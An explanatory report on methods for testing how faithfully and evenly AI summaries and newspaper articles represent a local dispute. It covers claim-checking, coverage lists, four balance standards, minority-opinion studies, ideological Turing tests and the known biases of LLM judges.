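A score of 79.5 is less useful than it sounds when an account contains few errors. On average, GauntletScore accepted 82 per cent of supported claims and caught 77 per cent of unsupported ones. At those rates, it would wrongly reject about seven of the 38 supported claims in the invented summary and catch one or both of the unsupported ones. It would estimate faithfulness at about 0.79 when the true figure is 0.95, and most of the claims it flagged would be supported.

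Tools with similar scores can also disagree about which claims are wrong. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared two leading checkers of the time on 14 datasets. On five of them, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one tool were flagged by both. The checkers tended to reject correct statements in heavily reworded text. In summaries, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source's wording, which is the kind of claim that attribution drift produces.

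The bias against rewording could affect the comparison. Liu and colleagues found that human writers used a more varied vocabulary than models, so an automatic checker might reject more of a journalist's correct claims than a model's. Godbole and Jia advise comparing a checker's verdicts with human verdicts on the new kind of text before relying on the checker. The tester should do this separately for articles and summaries, and can then adjust each score for the checker's known error rates.

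Part of the disagreement comes from the human labels. Seo and colleagues re-examined 1,749 benchmark examples and found that 6.7 per cent had the wrong label and 9.1 per cent were ambiguous. Correcting the errors and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth in their ranking. Some cases depended on knowledge that either the model or the annotator lacked. In one, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as names for the same football club, which an annotator might not know. A thread full of local nicknames would cause the same problem.

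Their method of finding bad labels suggests a sensible way to divide the work between models and people. Models checked every example, and people examined only the 20 per cent or so where a model made a well-argued case against the label. In a test of articles and summaries, people should also check a random sample of the claims on which the models agree, because models can make the same mistake. The people took about four minutes per example. At that pace, two people each checking all 80 claims from the high street accounts would need nearly 11 hours between them, and longer if they also had to find the evidence.

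### Why people should check one claim at a time

Human checkers can overlook an error when the text around it is correct. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied collections of summaries in which each whole summary was labelled faithful or unfaithful. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Five language models judged every sentence separately, and the study then compared the labels with two predictions, one based on the worst sentence in the summary and one based on the average of all its sentences.

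If people had followed the rule, their labels should have matched the worst sentence more closely than the average. Instead, the labels matched the average more closely with all five judging models in two of the four collections, and with three of the five models in the other two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people tend to pass a summary when most of it is right.

The evidence from whole summaries is weaker than it looks. HaluEval, one of the two collections with a consistent result, assumed that the original summaries were faithful and used ChatGPT to write unfaithful ones, so its labels do not come from people rating summaries. In the other collection, over half of the sampled sentences were fragments or too unclear to judge.

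A follow-up on single sentences is more convincing, because people had labelled those sentences directly. Zhang and colleagues split each sentence into about five smaller claims and again found that the labels followed the average across claims. All five models rejected at least one claim in 14 per cent of the sentences that people had passed in one collection, and in 10 per cent in a second. The researchers examined ten of these sentences from each collection and confirmed errors in four from the first and five from the second. Very roughly, one in twenty of the sentences that people had passed contained an error.

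Some of the errors would matter in a planning dispute. One sentence said that a city would provide a 10.4-acre site for housing, when the source contained only a recommendation to approve the terms. Another said that a resolution passed unanimously, although the source recorded only that "the ayes have it".

Checkers should judge one claim at a time and never give a verdict on the whole account. The tester can mix claims from the model's summary and the press coverage in random order and hide which account each came from, so that a fluent opening doesn't make checkers more lenient about later mistakes. Checkers still need to see the original sentence to understand a claim, and they should copy out the passage that supports or contradicts the claim before giving a verdict. Two people should check each claim independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and the tester should calculate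 the scores from their verdicts.

Automatic checkers seem to benefit from the same approach. Hobbs and Hinson looked at 15 news summaries that their system judged correctly but that one of its component models misjudged when it read each summary whole. In eight of them, the system got the right answer because it read the summary one sentence at a time.

### Weighting errors by how much they mislead

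The formulas weight all errors equally. If the article misspells a councillor's name and also reports that a disability group supports the closure when it opposes it, each mistake lowers accuracy by 0.025. A reader would hardly notice the misspelling, but would be misled about the group's position.

A tester can give each false claim a weight, add up the weights and divide by the number of claims. For example, a trivial error might count as 1, an error that would mislead a reader about a fact in the dispute as 3, and an error that reverses a party's position as 10. Suppose the article's four errors are three trivial ones and the reversal, while the summary's six are four trivial ones and two misleading ones:

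- Article: (3 × 1 + 10) ÷ 40 = 0.33
- Summary: (4 × 1 + 2 × 3) ÷ 40 = 0.25

A lower figure is better, so the summary now ranks above the article despite containing more errors. But this order depends on the weights. If a reversal counted as 5, the article's figure would fall to 0.20 and the article would rank higher.

A model's ranking can depend on which kinds of additions are counted. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates harmful additions to a summary from questionable ones and from harmless ones that a reader might welcome. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only harmful additions counted, but tied for seventh when all three kinds did. Annotators agreed less often when they had to use the "questionable" label, so a short scale with clear definitions is safer than a finer one.

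The tester should fix the weights before scoring, publish the unweighted counts as well, and state the weight at which the result changes. In the example, the two accounts tie when a reversal counts as seven trivial errors, and readers can decide whether a reversal is worse than that.

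## Scoring coverage and balance

An account can score perfectly for accuracy and grounding and still leave out half the debate, because both scores depend only on the claims it makes. Scoring coverage requires a list of what the account could have reported. Scoring balance also requires a standard, and in the high street example, whether the newspaper or the model does better depends on the standard used.

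### Listing positions and arguments

A *position* is an answer to the question in dispute, such as "Close the street only at weekends". An *argument* is a reason for or against a position, such as "The diversion sends lorries past the school". The list needs both, because an account can name every position without explaining why anyone holds it.

At least two coders who haven't seen either account should read the thread, the council papers, the rest of the press coverage and any interviews the tester commissioned, and separately list the arguments they find. They then compare lists, and a third person settles any differences. Publishing the agreed list before scoring stops anyone from adding an argument because one of the accounts includes it.

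A language model can write a first draft of the list, but it will miss some entries. For *DEBATEQA*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 extract points of view on nearly 3,000 debatable questions from three to five web documents per question. A manual check found that the model had captured 90.4 per cent of the valid perspectives in the documents. If a similar model then wrote the summary, it might miss the same perspectives, and the score would not reflect the omission. Xu and colleagues also used only documents from domains such as .edu, .org and .gov, which would exclude most forum posts.

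Three annotators then judged whether the documents supported each entry and whether it answered the question from a particular perspective. Their agreement was 0.66 and 0.60 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers removed 767 entries that at least two annotators had rejected.

Members of each camp should check the entry for their own side. Coders who support the closure might write that opponents "find driving more convenient", when the opponents' main concern is that disabled residents can't reach the pharmacy. Camp members can correct the wording and propose missing arguments, but they shouldn't edit the other side's entry. The tester must also stop them from splitting one argument into five to make their case look more extensive.

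*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a list of viewpoints depends on who proposed them, who judged them defensible and how the judges handled disagreement. It suggests allowing the list to vary between groups. In the invented town, the tester could score both accounts against each camp's own list as well as the agreed one, and report whether the ranking changes.

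### Merging near-duplicates

The number of entries grows quickly if nobody merges similar ones. *DOCKET* (2026), a test based on public comments about proposed US regulations, used a language model to extract about 78 framings from roughly 12 comments on each proposal. Many were near-duplicates, so another model grouped them. Without grouping, the 400 comments in the invented thread would produce about 2,600 entries at that rate.

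Duplicate arguments distort the coverage score. Suppose a debate has ten arguments and an account reports eight, so its coverage is 0.80. One of the two missing arguments is that the barriers delay ambulances. If the coders list it in four wordings, the list grows to 13 entries and coverage falls to 0.62 (8/13), although the account has not changed.

A workable rule is to list two arguments separately only if a reasonable person could accept either one and reject the other. "Customers can't park" and "Lorries can't deliver" stay separate because a shop could have one problem without the other. "Ambulances get stuck" and "The barriers hold up emergency vehicles" become one entry.

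Sometimes a broad claim includes a narrower one. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one entry states that birth order has no meaningful effect on the "Big Five" personality traits, and another states that it has no effect on four of those five. Anyone who accepts the broad claim must accept the narrow one, so the coders should put the narrow claim under the broad one and count the pair once.

Coders also need a rule for concessions. "Trade is down, but keep the street closed" contains an argument against the closure, but its author supports the closure. The coders should record the argument and count the author as a supporter.

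### Finding what an account leaves out

Checking an account sentence by sentence won't reveal what it omits, so the checkers have to start from the list and search the account for each entry. Two people should do this independently, marking each entry as reported, distorted or absent and copying out the sentence that reports it, if there is one.

*Coverage* = entries the account reports ÷ all entries on the list

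Suppose the high street list has four positions and 12 arguments. The article reports two positions and seven arguments, so its coverage is 0.56 (9/16). The summary reports three positions and eight arguments, which gives 0.69 (11/16).

A writer could get full coverage by including every objection anyone has ever made to a car-free street. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore pairs coverage with *validity*, the share of the account's viewpoints that are on the list. If the summary also contained one argument that nobody had raised, its validity would be 0.92 (11/12). Before counting an unlisted argument against an account, the checkers should search the inputs for it. If it is there, the coders missed it, and the tester can report the scores with and without it.

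Distortion is harder to measure. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, illustrate this with a toy debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. They scored summaries with BERTScore, a common automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72, higher than a correct paraphrase, which scored 0.62.

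They had a model read only the summary and write down what each speaker had argued, then compared the result with that speaker's own words. The swapped summary now scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. A human checker can likewise read only the article and write down what each camp wants and why, and the tester then compares the answer with the list.

Another approach is to ask people who hold a position whether the account includes it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used judgements from a US-representative sample of 1,208 people to score eight models' answers to 60 questions. The models' average coverage of the different viewpoints was between 0.35 and 0.41. The models were answering questions, so these scores do not show how much they would leave out when summarising a thread.

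The question in the original test is whether a person would feel that the whole answer represents their view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the question is only whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches theirs. The revised question is better for scoring coverage, because hardly anyone in a divided town would feel that a whole balanced article expressed their opinion.

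Simulated people are cheaper to consult but less convincing. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) built simulated lawmakers from Swiss legislative records and grouped them by viewpoint. It then compared parties' press releases on 12 proposals with short model-written statements. The score was the share of groups that the model's statement covered minus the share that the press release covered. The model's statements generally covered more. But a party usually writes a press release to look united, so a news report would be a harder test.

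Software is not yet good at finding omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested a method on 80 pairs of summaries in which one of each pair omitted a particular fact. The method changes that fact in the source, for example from "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should drop more if the summary reports the fact.

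The researchers measured how often the method rated a summary with the omission as more suspicious than one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the model, while the best method that used only the texts scored 0.64. When the researchers adjusted for the effect of harmless rewording, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, so the method was reacting partly to wording. Somebody also still had to decide which facts to look for.

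### Four standards of balance

*Equal space* means giving each position the same amount of text. Reporters who quote both sides follow a version of it, and so do some designers of AI tools. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that writes news articles from Reddit discussions. It summarises the arguments for and against, then merges the summaries with an instruction to represent both sides equally. In *MoDS*, Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025) also prioritise an even split over matching the sources' proportions, because they want readers to consider all sides before deciding.

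Giving each position equal space suits questions of value, but it misleads when a position has almost no support or the evidence has refuted it. Each position's share also depends on how many positions are listed. AutoJourn sorts opinions into "agree" and "disagree", so in a debate over closing a street, residents who want it closed only at weekends would have no category of their own.

*Space in proportion to participants* treats the account as a report of one discussion. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, follow earlier researchers who hold that a fair summary keeps roughly the proportions of its input. A more formal defence comes from voting theory. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses *justified representation*, a rule that protects groups large enough to deserve a place.

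Suppose a summary of the invented thread has room for eight statements. The thread has 160 participants, so each statement stands for 20 of them. Under the rule, if 20 or more people approve of the same statement, the summary must include a statement that at least one of them approves of. The rule therefore protects the 24 people who want weekend closures. It would protect the eight who doubt the traffic count only if the summary had room for at least 20 statements.

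The rule is also fairly weak, because a couple of very popular statements can satisfy it and leave the writer free to fill the remaining places with anything. A stricter version requires each chosen statement to represent about the same number of people, but several of the chosen statements can still make the same point.

A summary that gives each view space in proportion to its share of a forum thread misleads readers who assume the thread represents the town. *Space in proportion to public opinion* avoids this, and people who object that a forum is unrepresentative are applying this standard. It suits a council that wants to know what residents would accept. But a survey measures only the answers its designers thought to offer, so an objection that somebody raised last week would get no space. Many respondents may also have given the question little thought.

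Critics of false balance argue that each side should get space in proportion to the evidence for it. Balepur and colleagues accept this standard for some questions, excluding ones like "Is the earth flat?" because a balanced answer could spread misinformation. The standard works for settled questions of fact but not for questions of value, and it can mislead when the evidence is disputed. For example, a writer who trusted the council's traffic count would see little reason to mention the eight people who call it unsound.

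The right standard depends on what readers will use the account for. The tester should announce the choice before scoring and also publish the results under the other standards.

### The high street accounts under each standard

The checkers measure space by counting the words that describe each position and its arguments, leaving out background such as dates and street names. Suppose the article and the summary each use 200 words to describe the positions. The article gives 100 to supporters and 100 to opponents. The summary gives 120 to supporters, 60 to opponents and 20 to people who want weekend closures. The tester compares these shares with those in the thread and in a survey of the whole town.

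| Position (invented shares) | Article | Summary | Thread | Town survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the closure | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Against | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Weekends only | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Traffic count unsound | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The tester takes the difference between the actual and target share for each position, ignores the minus signs, adds the differences up and halves the total:

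*Imbalance* = ½ × Σ |actual share − target share|

A score of 0 means the account matches the target exactly. Halving the total avoids counting the same words twice, because any space one position gains comes from another. The score is therefore the fraction of the space a writer would have to reassign to match the target.

Measured against the thread, the article's imbalance is ½ × (0 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.20, and the summary's is ½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10. To match the thread, an editor would have to reassign 40 of the article's 200 words, but 20 of the summary's. Measured against the survey, the article's imbalance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.15 and the summary's is ½ × (0.20 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.20, so the article is more balanced than the summary.

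| Target (invented scores, lower is better) | Article | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Thread participants | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Town survey | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Equal space for all four positions | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Equal space for supporters and opponents only | 0 | 0.20 |

Scoring balance by equal space can also favour either account, depending on which positions are listed. The article divides its space equally between two sides, so it is perfectly balanced if the list has only those two, but half of its space is in the wrong place if the list has all four positions.

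Both accounts leave out the eight people who say the traffic count is unsound. If they are right, this is the most important objection in the thread, because both supporters and opponents may be relying on a wrong figure. But omitting it adds only 0.025 to each account's imbalance, whether measured against the thread or the survey, and misses only one of the 16 entries scored for coverage. Before scoring, the coders should mark any entry that would change the decision if it were true. The tester can then report separately whether each account includes the marked entries and what the evidence shows about them.

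Word counts also don't measure how an account treats each position. The article could give both camps 100 words, but put the supporters in the headline and let them answer every objection. The checkers should record whose view comes first, who gets the last word, and whether the account uses "explains" for one side and "claims" for the other.

### Minority opinions in model summaries

The fullest evidence on how well models represent small groups comes from DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings described in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). For each of ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and vaccination, it contains written opinions from 300 people representative of the US population, or 3,000 opinions in all. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions.

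Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers asked language models to make the same judgements. The correlation between the models' scores and people's never passed 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the human ratings, since only one person judged each item. The researchers then trained a small model on the human judgements, which raised the correlation to about 0.48, and used it to score summaries by 18 models.

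Those 18 models scored similarly, between 0.55 and 0.62 overall on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. So in a large thread, extra comments may do little to improve the summary.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked respondents whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. All 18 models represented those who answered "yes" less well than the other respondents. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

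The researchers also used software to pick out opinions that were unusual in content. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result. This comparison is less suited to the gap of 0.08, because the random groups matched the size of the software's selection.

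The researchers compressed the rating scale's eight points into the range from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.08 is roughly 0.6 of a point on the original scale. The gaps for unusual opinions are about a quarter to a third of a point.

Few people both held unusual opinions and thought they were in the minority. Many who thought they were in the minority held fairly ordinary views, such as one who was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. People with unusual opinions often did not realise they were unusual, including one who thought tariffs helped restart conversations about race. A summary could fail the hesitant person by dropping their doubts, and the unusual one by leaving out their argument.

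The trained model, not people, scored these gaps, and it may underrate hesitant or unusual writing. The gaps are a clear failing if every participant should be represented equally well, but not necessarily if each view should get space in proportion to its supporters. A summary that met the second standard would describe rare views more briefly, and the people who held them would probably feel less well represented.

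### Speaking order, language and party

Cunningham and colleagues studied longer and more formal debates. They had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches, and measured how much of each speech someone could recover from the summary. When simply told to summarise, most of the models represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured early speakers, while two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late ones and often ignored the middle entirely. The paper describes GPT-5 in one place as free of the problem, but its figures show that GPT-5 has it too, though much more weakly than the other models.

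Some of this may reflect how the Parliament works. People responsible for a proposal often speak first and last, and a human writer might also give them more space. The researchers controlled for party and language in separate analyses, but not for a speaker's role.

Other researchers have found no effect of order. DeliberationBank tested two models, each summarising up to 1,000 comments, and found no consistent advantage for any position in the list. The paper still lists "order bias" among its findings, but its analysis is the better guide. Huang and colleagues also found no significant effect when they rearranged news articles.

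The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether the summary attributed the right views to each named speaker. If a speaker in the middle of the debate repeats an earlier point, the summary can keep the point and drop the speaker. Their study would count that as an omission, but DeliberationBank would not, because there an opinion counts as represented regardless of who it is attributed to. A tester who cares about both attribution and the representation of opinions should score them separately.

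Cunningham and colleagues also found that the summaries were less accurate for speeches in less widely used languages, even when the models worked from official English translations. This could partly be measurement error, because the translations may have lost details and the software that compared the texts is less reliable for those languages.

Most of the models, especially the two Claude models, also represented left-of-centre parties more completely. They mainly left out more of what other parties had said, and did not misreport it more often. Phi-4's summaries showed this bias only after the researchers reduced the effect of speaking order, because its earlier summaries had left out so many speakers entirely.

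Huang and colleagues looked for political bias in summaries of news. They grouped articles from left, centre and right-leaning outlets by event, and had 13 openly available models summarise each group. They measured fairness in two ways, comparing the space given to each leaning with an equal split and with its share of the articles. Models that did well on one measure tended to do worse on the other, which is hard to avoid when the articles are not evenly split. The models generally gave centrist perspectives too little space and partisan ones too much.

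Larger models were not consistently fairer. Medium-sized ones, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, usually had the best overall results within their model families. But the researchers labelled each article by its outlet's general leaning, so a moderate article in a right-wing newspaper would have counted as right-wing. They also used software to classify the summaries and did not have people check the scores.

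### Instructions and procedures that help

Telling a model to be fair does not reliably make its summaries balanced. Cunningham and colleagues found that adding the instruction "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary" had no significant effect on speaking-order bias in any model. Huang and colleagues tried several instructions for reducing political bias. Some improved the balance between left and right for some models, but in all three model families, coverage fell because the summaries mentioned fewer of the people and organisations in the articles.

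Changing the procedure worked better. Cunningham and colleagues had each model summarise every speech separately under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. The model then combined the entries under each heading and wrote the final summary from those. This reduced the disadvantage of speaking in the middle of a debate for all the models that had shown it, but did not remove the differences between languages or parties.

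MoDS, a method from Balepur and colleagues, gives each document its own "speaker", which answers questions using only passages from that document. One model plans the topics. For each topic, another model acts as moderator, choosing the relevant documents and writing a question for each one. The speakers answer with points for and against. The system collects the answers in an outline and writes the summary from it.

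The researchers tested MoDS with GPT-4 on debatable yes-or-no questions, with about ten documents for each. On one set of questions, GPT-4 cited 59 per cent of the documents when given them all in a single prompt that told it to use as many as possible. With MoDS, it cited 87 per cent. It cited 79 per cent when it summarised each document separately and merged the results, so most of the improvement came from handling documents one at a time. MoDS had a clearer advantage within individual paragraphs, where it cited 61 per cent of the documents and the next-best method cited 47 per cent.

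In a study using the same set of questions, 76 users also rated MoDS summaries as more balanced than those from the single prompt, at 4.03 out of 5 against 3.55, and found the two almost equally readable. But the measure of coverage is lenient, because a document counts as covered once the summary cites it, even for a minor point. The documents were also split fairly evenly, with about 62 per cent on the larger side, so a summary could come close to giving the sides both equal and proportional space, whereas in a lopsided thread it would have to choose between them.

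Users can also reduce coverage by writing about themselves. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the range of claims people had made in online discussions, and found that coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. A request such as "I run a shop on the high street. What are people saying?" could therefore produce a narrower summary than the question alone.

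To adapt a system like MoDS to a thread, a designer would probably group similar comments and give each group a speaker, because giving each of the 160 participants one would be slow and expensive. Grouping could bring back the original problem, though. If the system grouped the eight people who doubt the traffic count with the opponents, their objection could disappear before it reached a speaker.

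## Choosing judges and analysing the results

An account can list every argument against the high street closure, give those arguments the right amount of space, and still word them in a way no opponent would recognise. Counting won't reveal this, so the tester also has to ask people or models to judge the account. Each kind of judge has different strengths and biases.

| Judge | Can assess | Likely bias | How to detect the bias |
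|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the dispute | Whether the account states their own case properly | Seeing neutral text as hostile | Ask both camps about the same text |
| People quoted | Their own quotations | Wanting to look good | Compare their complaints with a recording |
| Subject experts | Technical claims, such as a traffic count | Loyalty to a profession or a past client | Ask about past work; use two experts who disagree |
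| Journalists | Sourcing, attribution, missing context | A stake in the press doing well | Put different labels on the same text |
| Lay readers from both camps | Clarity and apparent fairness | Favouring fluent prose and their own side | Plant known errors; compare the camps' scores |
| LLM judges | Many narrow questions, quickly | Favouring their own writing, longer texts or one position in the order | Swap the order; use several models; compare with people |

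Participants know best whether an account describes their view correctly, but they are poor judges of the account as a whole. Partisans tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the *hostile media effect*. Feroz and Kunst (2026) note in *Can AI Debias the News?* that the effect has appeared consistently across topics and countries. If both camps call the same article biased against them, the cause is more likely to be the readers than the article. If only one camp complains, the tester should look harder for a fault in the text.

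People quoted in the article can check their own words, as they did in the newspaper accuracy surveys. The tester should ask commenters whose posts the summary cites the same questions. Otherwise, only the newspaper will attract complaints.

The choice of expert can change the result. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a study in which ordinary people's credibility ratings were closer to journalism experts' ratings than to science experts'. A traffic engineer might therefore reject an article that an editor would accept. The engineer is the right judge of the traffic count, but has no special knowledge of what shopkeepers think.

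Journalists who act as judges have an interest in the outcome, as they did in the EBU study. To measure how this affects their scores, the tester can show half of them a text with a reporter's byline and the other half the same text labelled as AI-written, and explain the deception afterwards. If the journalists were assigned at random, a large gap in scores must come from the label.

The evidence on lay readers is mixed. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which small, politically balanced groups predicted whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true. Another study found that even well-informed crowdworkers did worse than professionals. This may be because fact-checkers leave the page and compare it with other sources. Lay readers are therefore better at judging how an account reads than whether it is true, unless the tester supplies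 the evidence.

### Asking whether a camp recognises its own view

A stricter test of fairness is whether a camp's members would accept that one of them might have written the account of their view. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the original version, the *ideological Turing test*, on Econlib (2011). Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests* quotes his proposal, in which Caplan would join five real liberals in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor.

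In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) asked 600 people on opposite sides of Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination and veganism to write three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if members of the imitated camp agreed with it at least as much as they typically agreed with genuine reasons from their own side. About 54 per cent of imitations passed on vaccination, 65 per cent on Brexit and 71 per cent on veganism.

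Comparing imitations with genuine reasons is essential. When Brand and colleagues instead required a rating of "agree" or "strongly agree", only 32 per cent of vegans' imitations of non-vegans passed. But non-vegans rated genuine non-vegan reasons only 4.5 out of 7 on average, and 71 per cent of the imitations passed against that baseline. Econlib also describes a 1972 experiment in which hawks rejected 11 of 40 statements by other hawks as too extreme.

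In the invented town, the tester would take the passages that give the opponents' case from the article and the summary, and mix them with statements by real opponents. Brand and colleagues put every reason into the first person and removed insults so that the wording wouldn't reveal who wrote it, and the tester should do the same. Other opponents would then judge whether somebody on their side might have written each statement. If they accepted 75 per cent of the genuine statements, 72 per cent of the summary's and 50 per cent of the article's, the summary would present the opponents' case almost as well as opponents do themselves.

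Outsiders can imitate a camp's views well. *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which members of each US party wrote 100-word statements as themselves or as the other side, and both sides' imitations were convincing. But camps have factions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) points out that some libertarians argue from natural rights and others from consequences, so any imitation will strike some libertarians as wrong. The panel of opponents should therefore include disabled residents as well as shopkeepers.

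Vague statements also pass too easily. Nearly everyone in the town would accept "I want a street that works for people", so the tester needs the coverage score as well. Some models may also have an advantage on this test in particular. *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* (Harvey, 2025) reports that Anthropic has been training Claude to pass it since early 2024.

### Using language models as judges

LLM judges are cheap enough to score every account many times, and they sometimes agree closely with people. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), GPT-4o's scores for the partisanship of 250 news segments correlated at 0.92 with human scores. But the researchers had chosen segments ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Two careful accounts of a road closure would be much closer together and harder to rank. When models judged summaries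 of public opinion for DeliberationBank, their correlation with human judgements never exceeded 0.4.

Models also differ in how strict they are. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had four models rate articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, xAI's rival encyclopedia. All four found more bias in Grokipedia, but they differed widely in how often they called an article neutral. Because one judge's "neutral" rating means little by itself, the tester should have the same judges score both accounts and use the difference between the scores.

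*Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists three documented biases in LLM judges: they favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. Giving all answers the same word limit deals with the first. To address the second, Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, asked each judge twice, swapping the order of the two answers the second time, and discarded any verdict that changed.

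Mahbub and Feng studied the third using reading-comprehension questions with known answers, so they could tell when a judge preferred its own wrong answer to another model's right one. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answers in 73 per cent of comparisons, but those answers were better in 66 per cent. Judges were more likely to prefer their own wrong answers if they recognised them as theirs.

Some of judges' measured preference for their own output may have other causes. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), a corrected measure reduced apparent self-preference on maths problems by at least 59 per cent in all five models tested. Even so, there is little downside to choosing judges from companies other than the one whose model wrote the summary.

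Models are less reliable when they simulate partisan readers. Feroz and Kunst had a model soften the emotive words in ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal US broadcaster, and asked 176 Republicans to rate a mixture of original and softened versions. The softening had no detectable effect on how biased or trustworthy they found the headlines. The researchers then had six OpenAI models answer as those 176 people, based on each person's age, sex, race and attitudes. With every model, the simulated Republicans found the softened headlines less biased, by 0.24 to 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, so a tester who asked only simulated readers would have concluded that the softening worked.

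Newer models may be better at reproducing human judgements, but they vary. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) measured how much more credible people found content that matched their politics. GPT 5.2 reproduced 86 per cent of that gap, Google's Gemma reproduced 36 per cent, and Meta's Llama showed no gap.

As with automatic claim checkers, the tester should first compare an LLM judge's labels with people's, separately for articles and summaries. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), two people labelled 25 articles and 75 summaries for this comparison.

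### Sounding neutral and being neutral

Wikipedia requires its editors to write from a neutral point of view, which includes not using judgemental language and not stating opinions as facts. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium could apply these rules to 300 passages. Half were passages that Wikipedia editors had flagged as biased, and half were the editors' corrected versions.

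The models identified the biased passages with at most 64 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-3.5 labelled too many passages as biased, and Mistral-Medium too few. The models also tended to react to single words. For example, GPT-4 flagged "hypocrite" in a sentence that only reported what an advertisement had called Barack Obama. A judge that makes this mistake would penalise an account for quoting angry people accurately.

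The researchers then had GPT-4 rewrite biased passages. They showed 147 crowdworkers GPT-4's versions beside the Wikipedia editors' versions, in random order and without saying who wrote which. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70 per cent of the time. In a follow-up, people could also call the two versions equal. They did so in 21 per cent of cases, but still chose GPT-4's version more often than the editors'.

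The crowdworkers may have preferred GPT-4's versions partly for their prose, since they also found them more fluent in 57 to 65 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4 removed 79 per cent of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37 per cent of its removals matched theirs, because it also polished grammar and style unrelated to bias.

The crowdworkers were sometimes right to prefer GPT-4. One passage said that a herbal clinic "can treat" various conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", while one of GPT-4's versions used the more careful "claims to treat". But in another passage, which described a photographer as "noted", GPT-4 replaced that word with a longer phrase that broke the rules just as badly.

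These models are old, and current ones probably recognise bias better. But the study still shows that a model can be poor at identifying biased text and yet write text that readers consider neutral. In a comparison with newspapers, the tester should report readers' ratings as "perceived neutrality", separately from the balance score.

### Blinding and a common style

Judges shouldn't know who wrote each account. The tester should remove bylines, logos and layout, show the accounts in random order, and not tell judges which result anyone expects. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, warn that crowdworkers may otherwise answer partly according to what they think the researchers are looking for.

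Judges may still be able to tell who wrote an account when the names are hidden, because many readers recognise a model's habits of phrasing. They can also guess from the sources, since an account that cites only forum users probably came from the model, and one that quotes an interview with a councillor probably came from the reporter. The two-by-two design removes this second clue, because a journalist and a model each write from both kinds of material.

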